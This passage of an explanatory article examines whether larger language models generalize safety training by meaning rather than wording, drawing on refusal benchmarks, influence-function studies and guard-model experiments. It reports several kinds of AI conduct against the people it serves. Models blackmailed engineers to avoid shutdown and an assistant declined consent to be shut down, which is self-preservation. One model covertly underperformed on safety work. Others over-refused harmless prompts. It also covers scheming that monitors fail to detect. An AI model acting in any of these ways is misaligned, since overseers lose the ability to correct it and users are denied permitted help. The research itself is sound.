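# Whether larger models generalize safety training more abstractly

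## What abstract generalization of safety training means

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, which gives it grammar, facts and skills but no consistent way of handling harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. Safety training is any training during or after pretraining that aims to make the model behave safely.

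Safety training comes in two main forms. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, developers collect requests with good answers and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades often come from a preference model, a second model that has learned from many comparisons which of two answers people prefer. When another AI system makes those comparisons by following written rules, developers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A good answer doesn't have to be a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with a method that trains models to give safe answers instead. But refusals are easy to count, so much of the research is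 about them.

No training set can contain every request a model will receive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the standard safety data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat, with no examples of the model using software tools. That data had been enough for chatbots. But in fictional tests where the model worked as an agent, taking actions by itself, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this largely to the gap in the data.

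This is why researchers are interested in out-of-distribution tests, which use cases that differ in kind from those in training. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, half of the prompts in a fixed set of attacks came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. A good score on familiar cases cannot replace such a test because, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a network can learn many patterns that explain the same training data equally well. In a toy demonstration by Anthropic, two models received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences after an earlier stage of training that differed between them. They learned two different values, which showed up in their opinions on art and transport.

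### Surface and semantic generalization

Safety training generalizes abstractly, or semantically, when the trained behaviour carries over to new inputs because they share a meaning or an underlying principle with the training examples, even if the wording differs. If the behaviour carries over because the inputs share words or format with those examples, that is surface generalization.

Generalizing by meaning and generalizing by wording are hard to tell apart in everyday text, where similar meanings tend to come in similar words. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) formalizes the distinction by giving every prompt *S* semantic features and surface features *n(S)*. A "wrapper" τ rewrites the prompt, which shifts its surface features by *n(τ(S)) − n(S)*. If the meaning stays the same and the surface features change a lot, a model that has learned the meaning should make the same decision as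 before. In that analysis, training supports this only for the kinds of surface variation it covered. The model may still behave well on other kinds, but the training data does not guarantee it.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Developers start with a small and a large model from the same family, neither of which refuses anything yet. They train both on the same 1,000 English requests for help breaking into someone else's email, each paired with a refusal. Most of the requests contain "hack" or "password". The developers then test both models on five kinds of new prompts, with 100 of each kind.

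| Kind of prompt | Example | Right response | Small model refuses | Large model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same style as training | "How do I hack my boss's email password?" | Refuse | 98 | 99 |
| Rewording | "My ex locked me out. How can I read her messages anyway?" | Refuse | 35 | 92 |
| Translation | The same kind of request in Polish | Refuse | 20 | 88 |
| Agent task | An instruction to open a colleague's inbox with leaked login details | Refuse | 12 | 70 |
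| Harmless lookalike | "How do I stop people trying to hack my email password?" | Answer | 61 | 5 |

The top row barely distinguishes the models, since both pass. In the rows below it, the small model refuses less often when harmful prompts lack the familiar words, and more often when harmless prompts contain them. It refuses 61 harmless lookalikes but only 35 harmful rewordings, as one would expect of a model that has learned to react to "hack" and "password". The large model's refusals depend on whether the request is harmful. Its 70 on agent tasks suggests that the training also generalized to actions, though incompletely.

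If the large model instead refused 90 of the lookalikes, its results on the four rows of harmful prompts would look as impressive as before, but it might simply be refusing anything to do with email accounts, or anything at all. Without the false refusals in the bottom row, we couldn't distinguish a model that has grasped a principle from one that has become indiscriminately cautious.

Real models have failed in this way. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, run with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including a question about where to buy a can of coke, and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed this to "lexical overfitting", or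 excessive sensitivity to particular words. This was the largest model in its family, so size had not prevented the false refusals. Deleting the system prompt cut full refusals to 14% without any retraining. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested, so a low rate of false refusals proves little by itself either.

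Evaluators now commonly score models on false refusals as well as harmful answers. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless counterparts, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. False refusals can fall without a change in model size. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), multilingual safety training cut them from 20.8% to 6.2% on harmless English prompts for one model, Apertus.

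Refusal counts can still mislead. *RefusalBench* (2026) records a refusal rate of about 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 on benign biology prompts, but when a user gets no answer, a separate filter may have blocked the request. Anthropic expects the classifiers that guard its Fable 5.1 model to block some benign uses, and those blocks are not evidence of what the model learned. Refusal counts also miss cases where a model underperforms without openly refusing. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing this on legitimate safety research, where it completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist, against 16% in comparable work on capabilities. OpenAI's engineers suspect that safety training accidentally rewarded covert avoidance.

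The translation and agent rows also have real counterparts, and neither closely resembles the invented table. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour. They retrained both on 2,889 English examples and tested them in 12 European languages. In the six languages with the least training text available, unsafe answers fell from 59% to 3.3% for the 8B model and from 69% to 9.1% for the 70B model. So most of the training's effect carried over to other languages at both sizes, but the larger model did worse. The smaller model often replied in English to questions in other languages, which may explain some of its advantage, while the larger one almost always replied in the language of the question. Both models had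 also been through safety training before, so the retraining may have restored earlier behaviour rather than generalized from the new examples.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five models matched requests, first in plain chat and then as agents with tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Size did not predict this rate, which was 10% for a 7B model, 52% for a 14B model and 23% for a 70B model. I would not read much into that ordering, partly because the five models come from five families with different training.

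The 7B model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, so its low figure partly reflects how rarely it used tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found the same difference between refusals in text and behaviour with tools, and *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extends the finding to models that control robots.

### What "larger" means

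Scale, strictly speaking, is the number of parameters in a model. The amounts of training data and computation usually grow with it, and people often call a model "larger" when all three have grown.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying either the parameters or the text by ten multiplies the computation by ten. If a model trained with more computation generalizes better, the cause could therefore be its larger capacity or the wider range of wordings in its training text. The number of safety examples is a separate quantity, which a developer can raise without changing the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computation.

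Comparisons between commercial models mix up even more factors. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes one pair of models that differ only in their safety training and another pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that also differ in architecture, data and overall capability, so only the first pair can isolate the effect of safety training. Isolating the effect of size would take a single model family with identical safety data at every size, which is roughly what Krasnodębska and colleagues had. Other factors can also matter more than size. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which uses tasks resembling invented languages, Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning switched on beat the much larger GPT-4o on some tests. The analysis is exploratory, but it hints that training may predict abstraction better than parameter count does.

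### What a model can recognise and what it is disposed to do

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in Polish because it doesn't understand the request. Its safety training has failed to generalize only if it understands the request and answers anyway.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built a measure for this, which they call elicitation. They trained models to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better, using one kind of task, and tested them on another. Elicitation is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the model reaches when it gets training examples from the new task as well:

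*elicitation = accuracy after training on the old task ÷ accuracy the model is capable of on the new task*

A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems scored 84% on questions about US history, or 87% of what it was capable of. That result alone suggests the training taught a general idea of following instructions. But the same kind of model also preferred plainly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger ones did better on new tasks that were very different from the training task, but they did not improve on average on tests designed to reveal whether a model had learned a specific wrong lesson. All of these models judge answers rather than write them, and they are small by current standards.

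Safety training can leave the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. In *XSTest*, Llama 2 mostly recognised that a question about killing someone in a video game concerned a game, but still refused. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) studies harmful requests and reports that ordinary refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks, and that training the model to reason through safety guidelines helps it use knowledge it already has. Recognition and refusal may also come from different stages of training. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) offers an untested hypothesis that pretraining in a language could affect whether a model recognises harm in that language, while safety training in the language could affect whether it then refuses.

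A larger model usually knows more languages and understands more indirect phrasing, so it could refuse more of the Polish requests simply because it can read them, even if it learned no more abstractly from the 1,000 examples.

### Three views

There are three main views of how model size affects safety training. One is that larger models learn more from what the examples mean and less from how they are worded, so the same training generalizes further. Much of the evidence for this view comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given training text counted slightly more. Another is that size strengthens whatever training teaches, good or bad, including backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue) and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task). The third is that the content of training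 matters more than model size. Kutasov and colleagues got as much improvement from 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas as from about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled their test. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks by mixing in a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction.

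## Influence-function evidence that larger models draw on meaning

The view that larger models generalize more abstractly comes mainly from one study. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which passages of training text most increased the likelihood of a given response in four language models of different sizes. The top passages for the smallest model mostly shared a few words with the prompt and response, while those for the largest more often shared their theme.

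The models had roughly 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and had only been pretrained. Many of the responses came from an early conversational assistant built on a larger model. The researchers used the same text at every size, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well each model writes.

A model could produce the same sentence by copying or by working it out, so a response alone reveals little about its origin. The training passages that most influenced the response reveal more. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains that if a model were splicing together pieces of its training text, those passages should contain nearly the same wording as the response. Passages that match only in theme suggest that the model has learned higher-level concepts.

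### From retraining to a formula

An influence function uses a trained model to estimate how adding a passage to the training data would have changed it. Measuring the change directly would require a full training run for each passage, which is impractical for a large model. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

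Let *z₁* to *z_N* be the *N* training texts and *θ* the list of all the model's parameters. The loss *L(zᵢ, θ)* measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* predicts text *zᵢ*. Training looks for the parameters *θ̂* that make the average loss, *J(θ)*, as small as possible:

*J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)*

Now suppose we add a text *zₘ* with a small weight *ε*. Training would then minimise a slightly different quantity:

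*J(θ) + ε L(zₘ, θ)*

The best parameters now depend on the weight, so we write them as *θ̂(ε)*. At *ε* = 0 they are the original parameters, and *ε* = 1/*N* corresponds to adding one copy of the text.

At the lowest point of any smooth function, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, collects the slopes for all the parameters. So at the new optimum:

*∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₘ, θ̂(ε)) = 0*

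This holds for every small *ε*, so the left side cannot change as *ε* changes. Differentiating with respect to *ε* and then setting *ε* to zero gives:

*H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(zₘ, θ̂) = 0*

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how sharply the loss curves as each parameter changes, and how the effect of changing one parameter depends on the others. Solving for the change in the parameters gives:

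*dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ̂)*

Nobody can read much from a list of billions of parameter changes, so the last step turns it into a change in something measurable, *f*. Grosse and colleagues chose the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response after the prompt. By the chain rule:

*influence of zₘ on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ̂)*

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient *∇L*, with its sign reversed, is the direction in which training on the new text pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian *H⁻¹* adjusts that push for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data, so the parameters move further in directions that barely raise the loss on that data. *∇f* measures how much the response's probability depends on each parameter. The ᵀ means we multiply matching entries and add the products.

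A positive score means that the text makes the response more likely. On the scale Grosse and colleagues report, a score of 1 would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. In eight queries they examined closely on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. A typical response therefore depends on many passages, and even the top-ranked ones each contribute only a little.

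### An example with two parameters

The following toy model, with invented data, decides whether to refuse a request. It gives each request a score, where 1 means "refuse" and 0 means "answer":

*score = a × w + b × m*

The input *w* is 1 if the request contains the word "hack", and *m* is 1 if the request seeks help breaking into someone's account. Each is 0 otherwise. The parameters *a* and *b* are the model's weights for the word and the meaning. The loss is half the squared difference between the score and the right answer.

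All 1,000 training requests contain "hack". Of these, 800 are harmful. The other 200 are harmless, but an overcautious annotator marked them for refusal too. The best fit is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the model has learned to refuse any request containing the word. A harmful request without it scores 0, and the model answers. We want to know which additional training examples would raise that score.

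For this loss, each entry of the Hessian is an average product of two inputs. The average of *w* × *w* is 1, while *w* × *m* and *m* × *m* both average 0.8:

*H = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 0.8]*, so *H⁻¹ = [5, −5; −5, 6.25]*

Suppose we add a harmful request, reworded to avoid the word "hack", and mark it for refusal. The model scores it 0 and the right score is 1, so its gradient is (0, −1). Multiplying by −*H⁻¹* gives (−5, 6.25), which lowers the weight on the word and raises the weight on the meaning. The score we care about equals *b*, the weight on the meaning, so the influence is 6.25. One copy among 1,000 examples should raise the score by 0.00625.

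| Example added | Influence on refusing a reworded harmful request | Estimated change in score | Change after actual retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded harmful request, refused | 6.25 | +0.00625 | +0.00621 |
| Harmless request with "hack", answered | 5 | +0.00500 | +0.00498 |
| Harmful request with "hack", refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the effect of the inverse Hessian. A harmless request containing "hack" shares neither input with a harmful request that avoids the word, so multiplying their gradients directly gives zero. But answering the harmless request requires a lower weight on "hack", which would spoil the 800 correct refusals unless the weight on meaning rose to compensate. The inverse Hessian accounts for this link between the two weights. The third row is zero because the model already handles such requests perfectly, so training on another one would not change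 it.

Researchers have to infer what a real language model draws on by reading the passages with the highest influence scores, because the model has no parameter labelled "meaning".

### Making it work at 52 billion parameters

The toy Hessian has four entries, but a full one for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹, too many to store or invert. Even if it could be stored, it might have no useful inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point.

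To deal with the second problem, Grosse and colleagues simplified the Hessian and added a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees that it has an inverse. The result estimates a nudge's local effect on the finished model, not the effect of retraining it completely.

They handled the table's size with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which comes from *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018), a paper on speeding up training. EK-FAC ignores interactions between different layers of the network, so each layer gets its own, much smaller table. It then replaces each layer's table with two smaller ones, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the error signals at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs,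 this replaces a table of a trillion entries with two tables of a million entries each.

The two small tables give new axes for the layer's parameters, chosen so that movements along different axes interact as little as possible. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each axis from sampled gradients. Inverting the full table then takes only simple arithmetic: convert the gradient to the new axes, divide each coordinate by the curvature there (plus the small constant), and convert back. Researchers do the most compute-intensive part once per model and can reuse the result for every query.

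In tests on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. It was also much better than multiplying the gradients directly. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained one of the query's keywords, compared with 10 of the top 50 from direct multiplication. Accuracy was measured against the local nudge because retraining would have taken too much compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence estimates by retraining 270 models, but each had only 67 million parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried.

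The remaining obstacle was computing a gradient for every passage of training text, which would take as much compute as pretraining if done for the whole corpus. Preselecting passages that share unusual words with the query reduces the work, but it is a poor way to study abstraction because it throws out passages that share only the meaning. For most of the analysis, the researchers instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and saved work by comparing each passage with many queries at once. These passages were a fraction of the corpus, so the researchers probably missed some that were more influential than those they found. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* later used a related method to search a full corpus of 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model.

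### The same queries at two sizes

In the best-known query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant declines and says it wants to go on living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages include a history of the Anglican church in America after the Revolution, a report on Israeli coalition politics and a complaint about stock market colleges. All of the top 20 passages share short strings of words with the exchange, such as "continue existing", but are at best vaguely related to it in meaning.

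For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage is a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. The second describes a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Lower-ranked passages include a chatbot's scripted answers about emotions and a story about an AI assistant that refuses to unlock its owner's front door. These passages share few words with the query, but many involve survival or conversations with machines.

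The complete top ten includes passages with no obvious connection to the query, including a conversation between geometric shapes, a commentary on American intelligence about jihadists and a story about a truck that a dealer never got paid for. One of the more relevant passages, in which aliens consider whether to let humans live, also contains the exact words "continue existing", so wording may still have played some part in the larger model.

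The parody query shows a clearer difference. A user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, asks for false answers, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant replies with a comic account of Justin Bieber's time in office, in which he makes Nickelback the official government band. The smaller model's 50 most influential passages all share keywords with the text, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", but have no deeper relation to it. The larger model's top 50 include political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. One of these passages describes imaginary Brexit-style border controls between villages on a Scottish island.

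In one arithmetic query, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant calculates the total, 72. The passage shown for the smaller model is about a legal dispute over an elevator accident, where the clips are pieces of hardware. Five passages that ranked above it only repeat tokens such as "add". For the larger model, the top passage solves a trigonometry problem, and the second calculates the average number of friends in a small group.

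The fourth query is code for binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The researchers replaced the informative variable names with single letters, so that only the logic would identify the method. The smaller model's top passage repeats the letters A, B and C. The larger model's third-ranked passage is a binary search in a different programming language, with ordinary variable names. The researchers displayed it because it was an interesting case, but the two passages ranked above it were also code. The smaller model's top 100 passages also contained code, though it was less related to the query.

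These examples are persuasive, but Grosse and colleagues did not calculate an overall abstraction score for each model size, so the trend depends on people's judgements of what the most influential passages have in common. They also set aside passages whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, without knowing whether those were errors or genuine effects.

They did hire crowdworkers to describe the six most influential passages for seven queries at three of the sizes. The workers found most of the passages relevant. Their descriptions, which include the passages with highly concentrated influence, also show that relevance does not rise steadily with size:

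| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a babysitter earn in 50 minutes? | German politics and five pieces of computer code | Mostly calculations, on subjects from medical tests to recipes | Four passages with maths problems, one on share prices and earnings, and a list of plumbing phrases in French |
| Where does a bullet go without gravity or air resistance? | All on bullets or the physics of motion, one with part of the question word for word | Some physics, but also Bitcoin and two rowing machines | Five on physics or bullets, one on photography |
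| Who was the first US president? | All on presidents or elections, four naming George Washington | Rome's last king, early airlines, the history of MTV and others | Two naming Washington as first president, others on *Doctor Who*, halal food and Indian politics |

The babysitting query follows the expected pattern. The only connection one worker could find between the smallest model's passages and the question was the dollar signs in a piece of code. On the other two queries, the smallest model's passages look at least as relevant as the largest model's, and the middle model's look least relevant.

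A likely explanation is that passages about George Washington nearly always contain his name, so matching words is enough to find relevant text. The larger model should have an advantage mainly where wording is a poor guide to meaning, as in satire or code with disguised variable names. Later work on much smaller models is compatible with this. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled study of grammar and other phenomena, found that some structures drew on more closely related structures as models grew. It expects more consistency for structures that a simple word pattern can identify.

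A test with famous quotations makes it unlikely that the method simply becomes worse at detecting shared words in large models. The researchers gave the models the openings of six well-known passages, including the first words of *Anna Karenina*, and looked for the training passages that most influenced the continuation. At every model size, these contained the quotation itself, so the method could still find exact wording when it mattered.

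### Korean and Turkish

Translation offers a stricter test because an English passage and a Korean sentence share almost no words. The researchers took two English queries, the shutdown dialogue and the statement that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. For each model, they found the ten most influential English passages. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English passages influenced the translations.

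At 810 million parameters, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew at 6.4 billion and again at 22 billion, and was strongest at 52 billion. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because overlapping words cannot easily explain it and the trend holds across all four sizes. But the evidence covers only two queries with ten passages each.

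The larger models were presumably better at Korean and Turkish, which may explain some of the gain, as with the Polish requests earlier.

### Where in the network the influence sits

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. EK-FAC treats the layers separately, so a passage's total influence is the sum of the layers' contributions, and researchers can see which layers contribute most.

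Averaged over 50 queries and 25,000 passages, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, but the pattern varied by type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. For dialogues in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, influence was also mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers.

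The researchers then ranked passages again, counting only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. In one query, the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent, gather resources, and "survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top passage was about businesses needing to "survive and thrive" in a changing market. With only the middle layers, it was an essay on why a machine with any goal would want to stop people from switching it off.

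The inflation query gave a similar result. The top passages for the lower and upper layers both contained "Consumer Price Index", the correct answer. The top passage for the middle layers didn't contain it, but discussed several other economic indicators.

A plausible reason is that wording matters least in the middle layers, since the lowest layers are close to the input words and the highest are close to the word the model is about to produce. The 810-million-parameter model showed a roughly similar pattern across its layers, but less consistently, and there was no clear pattern for arithmetic and code. That fits with the smaller model having less abstract knowledge of those subjects to draw on.

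### When the order of phrases matters

It mattered a great deal whether a training text read "The first President of the United States was George Washington" or "George Washington was the first President of the United States". The two sentences mean the same thing, so large models were not drawing purely on meaning.

Grosse and colleagues noticed that influential passages for this query consistently mentioned the presidency before the name. To test the pattern, they invented a fact that no model could have known: the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote training sentences and estimated how much each would help a model complete the statement with the name.

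Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first greatly reduced the influence. What remained did not change when the researchers deleted the part about the presidency, so it came from the mere appearance of the name, and the models had not transferred the fact. The result was the same for an invented substance called gleem, made of "hydrogenium and oxium".

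The effect also appeared in longer texts involving translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, the most influential passages mostly had English sentences followed by Mandarin ones. Reversing the order often reduced their influence by a factor of about ten or more. In one example, influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This happened at every model size.

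The researchers suggest that this has to do with which layers process a name. The lower layers represent a name the model has already read, but the model needs its upper layers to produce one. Training on "George Washington was..." changes how the model reads the name without directly changing how it produces it. The researchers also caution that full training might overcome this limitation in ways a local estimate cannot detect.

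This is an important exception to the trend. Changing the order blocks the influence, even though it preserves the meaning and nearly all the words. At 52 billion parameters, a good deal of influence survives translation, which replaces nearly all the words. Whether a model can apply what it has learned seems to depend both on how abstract its concepts are and on whether the training text used the concept in the direction that the new situation requires.

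### Imitation at a higher level

For the largest model, the influential passages for the shutdown dialogue are mostly science fiction about machines that behave like living things and want to go on existing. They suggest that the dialogue draws on such stories, which is a simpler explanation than the assistant having a goal and working out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving it.

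Two other queries fit the same explanation. In one, a user asks for a plan to make paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant proposes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. In the other, the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent. For both queries, the largest model's top passages are almost all about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI, including the thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. The smallest model's top passage for the paperclip query is mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

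Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating its training text without copying sentences. In the shutdown case, it apparently drew on a story about a human struggling to survive and applied the theme to an AI. They consider this only weak evidence against real planning. If a model had learned to plan from an enormous number of texts, no single passage would stand out in the method's results.

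The role-play results support the trend towards more abstract generalization in larger models, since the larger model connected passages by theme rather than by words. But more abstract generalization doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour, because the themes the larger model picked up included machines resisting human control.

### What it would mean for safety training

If safety training followed the same pattern as the translation test, an English safety example would have almost no influence on a small model's refusals in Polish, but much more on a large model's. In the formula, *zₘ* would be the English example, such as a request for help breaking into someone's email followed by a refusal, and *f* would be the log-probability of refusing a similar request in Polish. The same 1,000 examples would then protect a large model across many more wordings and languages, so developers would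 have less need to anticipate every way someone might phrase a harmful request.

If larger models learn from the meaning of an example, gaps in the data, such as the missing tool use in the safety data for Claude 4, would also be less dangerous. A refusal in chat should then have more influence on what the model does as an agent, because the two situations raise the same issue even though the text looks different.

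The word-order results suggest that texts describing the desired behaviour before the situation could have less effect than one would expect from their content, even in a large model. Most safety examples instead put the harmful request before the refusal, which is also the order in which a model meets them in use.

Influence functions could also help developers find out whether a model has learned a principle or a keyword. If the safety examples that most influenced a refusal were all about intrusion but worded differently, that would suggest the model had learned the principle. If they shared only a word such as "hack", developers would learn that the model might be relying on the keyword before an unfamiliar wording exposed the weakness. Anthropic gave a similar reason for naming fine-tuning as a next step for the method, which is that any training stage meant to align a model could have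 surprising consequences.

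## Experiments in which larger models learn broad principles from safety training

Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models with no further training, so their findings apply to safety training only by analogy. Researchers came close to a direct test in 2026, using classifiers that recognise unsafe conversations and models facing moral dilemmas. The most striking result is from 2023, when Anthropic trained models of five sizes on judgements derived from one broad principle.

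### Safety classifiers at three sizes

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which read a conversation and estimate how likely it is to be unsafe. They started with three sizes of pretrained model from each of two families and trained them all on the same 85,164 labelled conversations. They excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse), insecure code, and scheming, where the assistant notices a test and hides a harmful plan.

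Each guard model's threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations each model caught. The last column averages only the seven unseen kinds, while the published average also includes the familiar kind.

| Guard model | Familiar harm | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Insecure code | All seven unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
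| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 12.4% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 26.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 32.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 28.5% |

Larger models trained on the same examples were better at detecting kinds of failure that the examples did not contain. But the gain was modest, and in the Gemma family nearly all of it came between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The larger Qwen models were worse at detecting scheming than the smallest one. No model detected any insecure code, and none detected more than about 3% of the conversations in which an assistant deceived the user about its tools. Function calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", and Feng and colleagues suggest that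 the guard models learned to treat all function calls as safe. Adding detectors for unfamiliar-looking conversations to the 1.5B Qwen model helped about as much as making it 20 times larger.

Among companies' released guard models, a larger version can be less accurate than a smaller one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measured 62.4% accuracy for ShieldGemma 2B and 54.7% for the 9B version, and 59.9% for Llama Guard 3 1B and 48.4% for the 8B version. These versions may differ in more than size, so the controlled comparison deserves more weight on this question.

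### Moral dilemmas at two sizes

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested what models would choose to do themselves. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, then fine-tuned the models on 300,000 conversations in the same voice. They tested the models on dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them.

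At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the reflections chose the risky option about 2 percentage points less often than a model with ordinary pretraining and the same fine-tuning. At 3 billion parameters, the difference was 18 points. The advantage in resisting jailbreaks stayed roughly constant.

The larger model was also trained on five times as much text (500 billion tokens against 100 billion), so its size may not be the only reason it appears to have learned a broad principle. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, its training took about nine times as much computation, with its size accounting for less than a factor of two. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each option because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a quite different technique, ordering training examples in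 stages, also has a safety advantage that grows with model size.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, found little sign that larger models organise values differently from smaller ones. They measured how similar the internal representations of 66 values were to one another, comparing Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8 and 30 billion. In the models they used for preference training, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.92 for Olmo and 0.93 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that both sizes ranked every pair of values identically. A larger model might still apply a newly trained value more widely, but its representations would relate values to one another in much the same way.

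### One principle in place of a list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a model could learn generally ethical behaviour from one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so they first needed a preference model to provide the reward.

The researchers began with five traits that an assistant might express: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and an insistence on having its own identity. They used a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters to generate more traits and 97,706 questions that might elicit them, such as whether the assistant would describe itself as ambitious. A 6.4-billion-parameter assistant, partly trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, then generated two answers to each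 question.

A 175-billion-parameter pretrained model then judged the answers. Its prompt contained some worked examples, the question, both answers and one of nine wordings of the principle, picked at random. One wording asks which response is "less risky for humanity in the long run". If the judge gave the two answers probabilities *P(A)* and *P(B)*, the training label was:

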